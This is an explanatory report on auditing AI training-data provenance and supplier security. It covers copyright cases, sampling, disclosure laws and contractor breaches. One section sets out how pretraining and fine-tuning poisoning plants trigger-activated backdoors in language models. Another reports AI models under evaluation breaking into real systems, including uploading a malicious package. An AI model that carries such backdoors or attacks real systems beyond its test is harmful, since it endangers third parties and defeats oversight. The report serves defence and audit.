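Keys, logs and planted credentials can show who opened a lab's files, but not where a file came from before the lab bought it. A lab can apply all of those controls to a dataset of stolen books. An auditor of bought data must answer four separate questions, and good evidence on one is of little help with the others.

| Question | Evidence | What the evidence can miss |
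|---|---|---|
| Did the seller hold the rights? | Chain of title: the contracts that connect the creator to the seller | A contract that allows publication but not AI training |
| Did somebody collect the data lawfully? | Consent forms and collection logs | Consent that people gave for another purpose |
| Is the data what the seller says it is? | Tests on the content, and checks with the original source | Convincing fakes |
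| Has anyone altered it? | File hashes and transformation records | Tampering before anyone computed the first hash |

### Following a purchase back to its source

Suppose a lab buys a million legal questions and answers from a data broker. The broker says practising lawyers wrote the answers for a website, which then licensed them to the broker.

To check the rights, the auditor picks some answers and follows each one back through the lab's contract with the broker, the broker's contract with the website and the website's terms for lawyers. Each contract has to pass on the right to train AI models. The oldest contract is often the weakest. For example, a lawyer who joined the website in 2012 may have let it publish answers without agreeing to their resale.

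A data broker could hold every copyright and still have collected the data unlawfully. If the data includes questions people asked on a website about a divorce or an arrest, it may contain personal details, so the auditor needs to see what those people agreed to and when. The collection log should also show how the broker got each page, because receiving an export from the website is very different from copying pages behind a login.

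The auditor can test whether the content matches its description. One test is to search for the answers in free public datasets, since the broker may be selling pages the lab already has. The auditor can also check dates. If the broker says it collected everything in 2023 and an answer mentions a 2025 court ruling, part of the description is wrong. The auditor can also ask the website whether a few of the named lawyers were ever members.

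File hashes are fingerprints like those that chips compute for attestation. The broker should send its list of hashes separately from the data, because anyone who swapped the files could also swap a list sent with them. If every hash matches, nobody changed the files between the broker and the lab, but this doesn't show what the broker or the website did earlier.

The lab then changes the data, for example by removing duplicates and names. A transformation record gives the hash of the data before and after each step, the version of the program used and the number of items. The auditor can rerun a step and compare the result with the record, or just check that the item counts add up. If the lab received 1,000,000 items and removed 80,000 duplicates and 5,000 items with personal details, 915,000 should remain. If 921,000 went into training, the lab has to explain the extra 6,000.

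### What a licensor's warranty proves

Most labs will not trace many items this way. They will rely on the licensor's warranty, a promise in the contract that the licensor holds the rights it is selling. If the promise is false, the lab can claim compensation, which shifts some of the cost to the seller. But the warranty isn't evidence of where the data came from.

An honest seller can give a false warranty. The broker may rely on the website's promise, and the website may rely on a box that each lawyer ticked. Three signed warranties could then rest on the same tick, which nobody checked. Some warranties apply only "to the best of the seller's knowledge", which gives the seller a reason not to check.

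A warranty doesn't bind the true owner either. An author whose book the broker had no right to sell can still sue the lab, which then has to recover the money from the broker. If a broker with $10 million in assets sold 500,000 pirated books and the lab had to pay $3,000 for each, the lab would owe $1.5 billion, and the broker could cover less than 1% of it.

A warranty that a seller holds the rights to its data can push the seller to check its sources before signing. It is more useful when the seller must attach supporting documents. CEN-CENELEC's *Trusted data transactions* (2025), a draft European standard, separates a seller's claim to hold delegated rights from the recording of the usage contract. An auditor can do the same by asking for both the warranty and the contract that gave the seller its rights.

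### The price of a bad origin: Bartz v. Anthropic

The $3,000 figure comes from a lawsuit that three authors brought against Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books without permission. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California says that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022 from the collections Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi. In 2024 it began buying millions of print books, often used. Service companies cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper.

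Judge William Alsup considered whether each use was fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission:

| What Anthropic did | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Trained AI models on the books | Fair use |
| Scanned print books it had bought, replacing the paper copies | Fair use |
| Downloaded pirated books and kept them in a permanent library | Not fair use |

The same novel could therefore be lawful in one folder and infringing in another, and an auditor could tell the copies apart only from a purchase record or download log. Alsup held that buying the book later didn't remove liability for the pirated copy. As a district court decision, his ruling doesn't bind other courts.

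No supplier sold Anthropic the pirated books, but the ruling also matters for suppliers that scan books. Alsup accepted the scanning partly because each digital copy replaced a paper one and Anthropic didn't share it outside the company. If a scanning company kept its own digital copies or resold the paper books, the lab's legal argument would be weaker. An auditor should ask for proof that the scanning company destroyed the paper books and its own digital copies.

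In court, Anthropic resisted disclosing which copies it had used for training, and took back a spreadsheet that showed the make-up of its training data. Judge Alsup counted the resulting gaps in the record against the company. A lab that wants to rely on its provenance records may have to show them to a judge, so it should keep them in a form it is willing to disclose.

Anthropic settled a class action for $1.5 billion. The settlement covers 482,460 works, at about $3,000 each before costs and fees, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July. The law allows up to $150,000 in damages per work, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion.

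The settlement ends claims against Anthropic only over past copying and training, and only for the listed works. Owners can still sue over the models' outputs, over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards, and over books that aren't on the list. Owners of another 1,802 works opted out in time. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own lawsuits.

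Anthropic must also destroy its pirated copies of the listed books. It told the court that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had earlier found that Anthropic trained models on parts of both collections, but both can be true if it never released those models commercially. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention Books3. An internal auditor could check the statement against the transformation records of each released model, and search backups and research folders for copies that were missed in the deletion.

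Two law firms have appealed their exclusion from the lawyers' fees, which the court cut to about $101.5 million, and a class member has appealed the settlement's terms. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of 23 November 2026. The rest will follow Anthropic's last instalment, which AI Law Wiki puts at $450 million, due by 25 September 2027.

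### Files from contractors' past jobs

Book piracy is easy to recognise once someone finds the download log, but misuse of office files is harder to spot. In January 2026 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a training-data firm, were asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* describes requests for both the finished work and its original instructions. The files could be documents, presentations, spreadsheets or code repositories, according to Storyboard18, and a company presentation specified the actual files rather than summaries.

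OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information before uploading files, and gave them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help. Legal experts warned that this relies on each contractor to recognise what is confidential. OpenAI declined to comment. The reports don't establish that any contractor uploaded a former employer's secrets, or that OpenAI trained a released model on such files.

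The main problem is the chain of title, the sequence of transfers from the original owner to the buyer. An employer usually owns what its employees write at work, so a former analyst can't license a spreadsheet just because they made it. Deleting the client's name doesn't change who owns it. The contractor and the labelling firm can both warrant that they have the rights without the knowledge of the company that owns the spreadsheet.

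Scrubbing also makes an audit harder. Removing names, logos and dates from a file protects the people in it, but the auditor can no longer tell whose permission is needed. The lab should therefore settle the rights before the upload. It could accept a file only if the owner has given written permission, or if the contractor made it while self-employed and kept the rights. Paying professionals to create new examples of the same kind of work is safer.

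An auditor could pick 60 uploaded files and ask the lab for evidence of permission for each one. If the lab can show only that the uploaders ticked a box confirming they had permission, it is relying on warranties from people who probably couldn't pay for a lawsuit.

### What public audits of datasets found

Little is public about the quality of the data that labs buy, and the best early evidence comes from free datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the sources and licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections that developers used for fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds. Experts chose widely used collections, and people recorded the details with some help from software.

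Researchers found that more than 70% of licences on popular dataset hosting sites were missing and that error rates exceeded 50%. Someone who uploads a copy of a dataset can choose a licence from a menu without asking the dataset's creators. If the choice is wrong, everyone who downloads that copy sees the wrong terms. An auditor who accepts the licence on a download page is relying on the uploader's choice.

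Some of the same researchers published two larger studies in 2024. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content carried restrictions on commercial use. *Consent in Crisis* examined 14,000 web domains and found that many had begun to restrict AI crawlers within a year. A collection log without dates is therefore of little use, since a website may have allowed crawling in March and banned it in June.

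These figures describe public datasets. A company that sells data for millions of dollars has more reason than the publisher of a public dataset to keep complete records, but also to hide any gaps in them.

### Standards and disclosure laws

A lab can avoid some of this confusion by making every seller answer the same questions. The Data & Trust Alliance, a business group, has written standards for this. Jotup's *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards* lists the eight subjects they cover: source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage, meaning the earlier datasets the data came from.

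Nineteen companies, including IBM, Pfizer and Walmart, wrote version 1.0.0 of the Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards, published in July 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. OASIS Open's *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance’s Data Provenance Standards* (2025) announced a technical committee to develop that version into a formal standard, with backing from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. The committee doesn't appear to have published a finished standard yet.

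The standards make missing information easy to spot, but they don't guarantee that the information provided is true. They work best when leaving a field blank has consequences. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) discusses their use in the company's data clearance process, which new datasets must pass before IBM's teams can use them. An auditor could check whether a lab's systems let engineers load a dataset whose "legal rights" field is blank.

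California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets that covers 12 topics. These include the sources, the collection dates and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) explains that the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems made available since January 2022.

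xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to overturn the law. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend it during the lawsuit, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). xAI appealed. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a group that supports the law, reports that xAI claims trade secret protection for data it obtained from others. CAIDP expected a decision later in 2026, and the law remains in force in the meantime.

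In its EU training-data summary, OpenAI ticked "other" when asked about commercial licences. The European Commission adopted the template for these summaries in July 2025. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline", so a lab can complete it without naming every seller. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), by researchers at the AI Accountability Lab and the Mozilla Foundation, sets out a framework for grading the summaries. A lab's auditors could apply this framework to a draft before publication.

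| | Status in December 2026 | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Voluntary; version 1.0.0 available, OASIS committee formed | Eight subjects that every seller should document |
| California's AB 2013 | In force; xAI's appeal apparently undecided | The lab's public answers on sources, dates, purchases and personal data |
| EU summary | Applies to new models since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 | The lab's public answers on licences and private datasets |

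Neither summary proves where a dataset came from, because the lab writes both. But the auditor can compare them with each other and with the lab's payments. Suppose the lab states in its California summary that it bought no personal data, but its finance team paid a broker $3 million for recorded phone calls. The auditor can report that discrepancy without listening to the calls.

### How many items does someone have to read?

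Documents can't show whether the data is sound, so a person has to inspect it. A short calculation gives the number of items to check.

Let p be the share of bad items in a large dataset. A randomly chosen item is good with probability 1 − p, so n random items are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the dataset is bad, and 5% is the usual limit. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

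n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of bad items to rule out | Clean items needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.025% | 11,982 |

For small shares, n is roughly 3 divided by p. The table assumes the reviewer finds no bad items. If the reviewer finds one, n in the first row rises from 59 to 93.

A sample of 59 with no bad items gives the auditor only 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the items are bad. In the broker's dataset of a million answers, 5% is 50,000. If the items were books and 4% were pirated, the lab would owe $120 million at the *Bartz* rate, and a sample of 59 would contain no pirated books about 9% of the time.

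The sample also has to be random. A broker that chooses which 59 contracts to show can produce 59 good ones from almost any dataset. The auditor should draw the items from the data the lab loaded and then ask the broker for the paperwork for those items.

### Can 250 documents be enough to poison a model?

Small samples are reasonable for faults that matter only when they are common, such as spelling mistakes, but deliberate tampering can matter even when it is rare. In one form of data poisoning, an attacker can plant a backdoor that changes a model's behavior only when it meets a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase.

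In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

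With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but the attack didn't succeed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and this made little difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

If 250 of the broker's million answers were poisoned, a sample of 59 would have about a 1.5% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would require a sample of about 12,000, which would take one reviewer 400 hours at two minutes per answer. If the reviewer recognised only half of the poisoned answers on sight, the sample would have to grow to about 24,000 to keep a 95% chance of catching one.

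Finding poisoned documents by reading is much harder in the data used to train a whole model. If the clean documents for the 13-billion-parameter model had the same average length as the poisoned ones, auditors would have to read about 1.85 million documents for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one, which is more than any audit team can read.

### How well has the finding held up?

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, but it isn't a very useful attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the study by Souly and colleagues doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. The largest model in the study was also much smaller than today's best. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment,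 extra training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with up to four billion parameters on poisoned data, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The attack was meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's program when triggered by a folder name containing "anthropic". Such a name could appear on a real machine without any action by the attacker.

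When 0.1% of the original training text was poisoned, the largest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. The backdoor survived all the clean training, and ordinary capability tests did not reveal it. Larger models were more vulnerable.

But 0.1% was about 100 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 or so in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model when the poisoned share fell to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the size of the 250-document attack, so a harmful backdoor may not need much more poisoned text than one that produces gibberish. The evidence is thin, because the team did each lower-rate run only once and its largest model was small by today's standards.

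Fine-tuning is more relevant to labelled data from contractors because its datasets are smaller. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo on data that taught them to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the Llama model's clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes the same pattern in earlier fine-tuning research.

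*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that poisoned examples taught models to answer in German even when mixed with far more clean data. With 1,500 poisoned examples, each run's highest rate of German answers was between 42% and 62%, regardless of how many clean examples the researchers added, up to 400,000. For one small model, 15,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, but in a single run, 2,500 mixed with 97,500 clean ones produced German answers 92% of the time.

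An auditor should therefore not accept the argument that a doubtful dataset is harmless because it makes up only 1% of the training mix. The number of documents an attacker needs is less certain. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the effect of poisoning scales differently in different regimes, although its experiments measured damage to performance on clean text rather than the effect of hidden triggers.

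### Finding poison without reading everything

Software can search a whole dataset for gibberish, odd characters or commands that download programs, which would catch crude attacks. But Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical notes. Genuine installation guides contain similar commands, so a search would produce a long list of harmless matches for someone to check.

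Provenance records can narrow the search if the auditor knows whom to suspect. Suppose 1,000 people each supplied 1,000 of the broker's million answers, and all 250 poisoned ones came from one person. A quarter of that person's answers are poisoned, so checking 11 of them gives about a 96% chance of finding one. An auditor who doesn't know whom to suspect would have to check 11 answers from each person, or 11,000 in total, which is hardly fewer than without the records.

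The records help much more once somebody finds a bad answer. The lab can then pull out everything else from the same person, search for the same unusual phrase elsewhere, and identify which models trained on the answer. Without a record of who supplied each item, it would have to discard the whole dataset or read through the rest. The lab can also limit how much one person may supply. With a limit of 50 answers, an attacker who wants to plant 250 needs at least five accounts.

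These checks don't help if an attacker altered the source before the seller copied it, because the seller's hashes would still match. Souly and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia before someone copies it for training. Comparing a sample with older or newer versions of the same pages could expose changes that the website's editors later reversed.

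The auditor can test the lab's records with a recall exercise. They pick one contributor at random, ask the data team to list every training file that contains that person's work and every model trained on those files, and measure how long the answer takes. If the team needs three weeks, a lab that learned a contributor had poisoned its data would probably keep training on that data for most of that time.

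## What happens when several developers share one annotation contractor?

A developer that can trace a poisoned answer to one worker still relies on the contractor that hired the worker. That contractor often works for the developer's competitors too, so one break-in can expose several developers' plans at once. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to write and grade training data, and its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays reporting by The Information that about 91% of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build large general-purpose models.

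### How the attack reached Mercor

The attackers started three companies away from the labs, by tampering with a security scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM's engineers used Trivy, and when they ran it, the attackers obtained the credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM is a free software library that connects applications to AI services, and Mercor's systems used it.

On 24 March 2026 they uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store programmers install software from. Both collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials from any machine that ran them.

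Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* that the compromised versions were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI ran the servers and because, at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 installs across all versions. The difference matters for an audit because a supplier that searched its logs for only the first 40 minutes would have missed nearly two hours of possible infections.

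Mercor confirmed on 31 March that the attack had affected it. It was the first victim to do so publicly, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Investigators linked the malicious versions to a group called TeamPCP, but another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have Mercor's data. Nolan (2026) reports that Mercor didn't answer specific questions about that claim.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated. According to Benzinga, OpenAI said the breach didn't affect its users' data and that it was reviewing its proprietary datasets. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also investigating but had not commented publicly on what it might have lost. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published its findings since.

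### Confirmed, claimed and disputed

Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that its investigation was complete. Its statement settles some questions and leaves others open:

| Question | What others have claimed | What Mercor has said |
|---|---|---|
| How much data did the attackers take? | Lapsus$ claimed about 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | No figure |
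| How many people did it affect? | The first lawsuit alleged more than 40,000 | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts, and no employees |
| Did the labs' secrets leak? | Press reports suggested that training methods might have | "Very limited" impact, because many customers use their own platforms |
| Did customers leave? | Meta said it had ended its work with Mercor | "All frontier labs" had increased their work with it |

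The sources in the second row may not disagree, because 40,000 people would be less than 1% of five million. The last row is harder to reconcile. teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta made its decision as part of a security review. Mercor's sentence could be accurate only if the company doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab, or counts only labs that were still customers.

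The 4-terabyte figure is still an unverified claim by extortionists, who benefit from exaggerating. Australian police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP in August, and estimated that its whole campaign had compromised more than 1,000 organisations and led to the theft of at least 300 gigabytes (Martin (2026), *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Because 300 gigabytes is a minimum, it doesn't disprove the larger figure. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro (2026)) gives another estimate, but it covers credentials that the malicious releases may have exposed, a looser measure than confirmed break-ins.

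Workers began suing on 1 April. By 22 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to Bindley (2026), in *USA*. The suits alleged that the breach had exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Some also challenge how Mercor collected the data. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative. No judgment or settlement appears to be public.

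The breach has done little visible damage to Mercor's business. Its revenue in the first half of the year was 70% higher than a year earlier, even though Meta's pause had not ended by July. Mercor has since raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, twice its valuation before the breach, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Contractors that serve several labs can evidently survive losing one, so a single lab has less leverage when it threatens to leave than it would with a contractor that has one big client.

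### Would a dependency inventory have caught it?

A dependency inventory lists every piece of outside software a company uses, with its version. If a lab's auditor had asked Mercor for one in February 2026, LiteLLM should have been on it and would have looked harmless, because the malicious versions didn't exist yet. The inventory would have been more useful on 24 March, when Mercor needed to find every machine that ran LiteLLM.

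Controls on updates would have been a better subject for the audit. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version automatically. A company can prevent this with a lock file, which fixes the version of each package and a fingerprint of its contents. It can also set a cooldown, which makes its machines ignore any version published in the past few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious versions until long after PyPI had quarantined them.

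An auditor can test the cooldown without waiting for an attack. The contractor's engineers publish a harmless new version of a package in a private test store that their build system uses, then rebuild their software. If the new version appears in the finished product that day, the cooldown isn't working. The auditor should repeat the test on a few engineers' laptops, because people often install tools there outside the normal process.

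Mercor hasn't disclosed how the malicious version got onto its systems, so outsiders can't be sure this test would have exposed the weakness. It probably would have if the auditor had picked the right systems. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends pairing it with a scanner that finds known flaws and letting the fixes for those skip the wait. A cooldown would still fail against malware that nobody noticed for four days.

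### Keeping the clients apart

Better update controls might have kept the attackers out. Separating clients limits what attackers can take once they are inside. A shared contractor needs this separation most, and a credential for one lab's project should not give access to another lab's.

Auditors who test only the project folders would probably miss the worst leaks. The samples Lapsus$ published appeared to include Slack messages and internal support tickets. Staff who serve several clients tend to discuss all of them in the same chat system, and may paste in task instructions when something goes wrong. The contractor's chat history could therefore reveal a lab's plans even if the lab keeps every dataset on its own platform.

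Suppose a lab gives its next model the internal name "Heron" and tells the contractor. The auditor can ask one of the contractor's employees who works only for another client to search the contractor's chat, tickets and shared drives for "Heron" while someone else from the contractor watches. The auditor needs only the number of results. If there are 340, the contractor has not kept its clients' information separate, even if its policy says it does.

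Before the Mercor breach, a lab could have used this search to find out how much of its information sat outside its own platform, and could then have had some of it deleted. The search would not have prevented the breach itself. Outsiders cannot judge how much difference the deletions would have made, because Mercor shared its findings about each customer only with that customer. A lab's internal auditors should ask for the findings and check them against the lab's own list of what it had sent.

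Information can also pass between clients through the contractor's staff. An auditor can check staffing records for project managers who have moved from one lab's work to another's, but can't check what they remember about the first lab's work.

### The second LiteLLM attack

In a separate attack on 21 October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, which was downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could access. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this version.

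*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a file containing a master key in a public code repository. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter an internal tool and found a token there that gave control of all LiteLLM's repositories.

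LiteLLM had also weakened a safeguard that week. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office, but LiteLLM had let any two engineers trigger and approve one so that it could publish fixes faster. The attacker had stolen credentials for two engineers. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the original rule anyway with the stolen owner's token, so keeping it might only have made the attack easier to spot.

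The old key still worked between May and October. Testing it would have revealed this, but a lab's auditors would have had no right to do so. LiteLLM's library is free to download, so a contractor can depend on it without signing a contract that could include an audit clause, and the lab is one step further removed from LiteLLM than the contractor is.

The cooldown is again the lab's practical defence, both at the contractor and on the lab's own machines. The October attack also gives Mercor's customers an easy way to check whether the company has improved. Mercor reported in June that it had audited all its outside software and now rotates its credentials regularly. An auditor can ask whether any Mercor machine installed version 1.107.0 on 21 October and, if none did, whether a control prevented it or Mercor was lucky.

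### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations got access for defensive work. On the day of the announcement, a small group from a private online chat also got access, through the environment of one of Anthropic's suppliers. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report of 21 April, reports that the group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits. A contractor's employee appears to have helped.

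The group reportedly knew those habits from the Mercor leak. If so, a breach at one supplier helped outsiders misuse access at another. But the evidence for this link is weak. The Next Web attributes the guess only to familiarity with Anthropic's other models, and Mercor has reported very limited effects on customers.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating and said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the supplier's environment. It doesn't appear to have published a fuller account, so outsiders don't know which supplier it was or what the group did with the model. The group reportedly said it was curious and meant no harm, but outsiders can't verify that.

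Testing whether departed workers had lost access would have missed this case, because the person involved reportedly still worked for the contractor. The auditor needed to test what current workers' accounts could open, including the model due for release the following week. That test would very probably have worked if the auditor had run it before 7 April in the right supplier's environment. A quarterly access review would not have helped, because the group got in on the first day.

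The group used Mythos regularly for up to two weeks, so checking the supplier's usage logs against its assigned work each day might also have exposed sessions that matched no task. Anthropic's statement referred to a report of unauthorised access, which suggests that its own monitoring hadn't detected the access first, although Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

After a breach at any contractor, a lab should assume that its internal names and addresses are public. Changing them protects the lab only briefly. The auditor should check that someone who knows a model's exact location still can't use it without permission.

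### When a competitor buys into the contractor

A contractor can become unsafe for a lab without a security breach, for example if a competitor buys a stake in it. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, then one of the best-known annotation contractors, which also worked for Meta's competitors. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year but now planned to leave. OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, which it had begun to reduce before the deal. Scale said that it remained independent and would keep protecting its customers' data.

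A change-of-ownership clause lets a customer end the contract if a competitor takes over the supplier. Many such clauses apply only when the buyer gains control, which usually means more than half the votes. A 49% non-voting stake might not have triggered one, so an auditor who only checked that Scale's contract had the clause would have missed the problem. A lab should write the clause to apply when a competitor takes any sizeable stake in the supplier or hires one of its senior managers. The clause should also require the supplier to return the lab's data immediately.

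A well-written clause would have been useful mainly for the instructions and datasets that Scale already held. It would not have stopped Meta's purchase or erased what Scale's departing chief executive knew about other labs' plans, and Google and OpenAI evidently didn't need one to stop placing new orders.

Some of that material was badly protected anyway. Later in June 2025, *Business Insider* reported finding at least 85 Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. They contained thousands of pages about Scale's work for clients including Google, Meta and xAI, and some were marked confidential. Scale said it would investigate and turned off public sharing. This is the easiest failure in the section to test for, since an auditor only has to open a sample of links to the contractor's working documents in a browser that isn't logged in. With that many documents exposed, even a small random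 sample would probably have found one.

### One faulty test environment, three labs

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well AI models can hack. It doesn't label data, but several labs use it, and labs also have to check the firms that test their models. In summer 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed or confirmed that a model had attacked real computer systems during Irregular's tests.

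Irregular's test machines were supposed to have no internet access. According to Anthropic, a "misunderstanding" with the firm left them connected, though the models had been told they were offline. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations in three incidents. In one of them, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it. An OpenAI model compromised a real website that had the same name as its fictional target. An Irregular spokesperson called the cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether other clients had been affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

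Keeping each lab's data separate would not have helped here, because Irregular could still have given every lab a copy of the same faulty setup. Each lab could have caught the fault before its own model started by starting a machine exactly as the contractor would for a real evaluation, then trying to reach a harmless outside address. The attempt takes about a minute, and it should have failed every time because the machines were meant to be offline. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the setup changes, since a change can connect a machine that was previously offline.

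A lab also needs to hear about faults that a contractor finds while working for someone else. Breach-notice clauses usually cover only incidents that affect the customer's own data, so a contractor could discover an open connection in one lab's tests and have no duty to warn its other clients. A clause could require the contractor to report any fault in shared equipment or software within a day, without naming the client that found it. Irregular refused to say how many clients were affected, which shows why labs can't count on learning about such faults from the news.

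### Is sharing worse than having a contractor each?

Sharing a contractor doesn't automatically raise a lab's own chance of a leak. Suppose any contractor has a 3% chance of a serious breach each year. Each of four labs then faces a 3% risk, whether they share one contractor or use four separate ones. With separate contractors, there is an 11.5% chance that at least one lab has a leak, but it will nearly always be only one. With a shared contractor, the chance of any leak is 3%, but a breach exposes all four labs' secrets at once.

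Sharing a contractor increases the risk of a breach if it attracts more attackers. The LiteLLM malware infected anyone who installed it, not just Mercor. But extortionists with thousands of sets of stolen credentials have to choose which to use first, and a company that holds several labs' secrets is an obvious choice. Leaked instructions are also worth more to a buyer who can compare four labs' plans.

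However, a bigger contractor can spend more on security. Mercor now pays for round-the-clock monitoring and regular attack tests by outside researchers, which a firm with one client and 40 employees might not be able to afford. Moving to a small private contractor could therefore increase a lab's risk. The 3% figure is invented, and nobody has published the breach rates needed for a real comparison.

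Labs also have few other firms to move to. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI compete with Mercor, and they too sell to several AI companies. Meta owned nearly half of Scale but was still buying from Mercor in 2026, so even a large stake in one contractor hadn't removed its need for another. If several labs left the same contractor in the same week, the remaining contractors might not have enough vetted doctors or lawyers to take on the work.

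A contractor's client list can also change. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and is seeking Chinese AI developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. An American lab may want to change which projects it sends to Mercor as a result, but it can do so in time only if its contract requires Mercor to notify it of new clients that compete with it, or if its supplier-risk team monitors news about Mercor.

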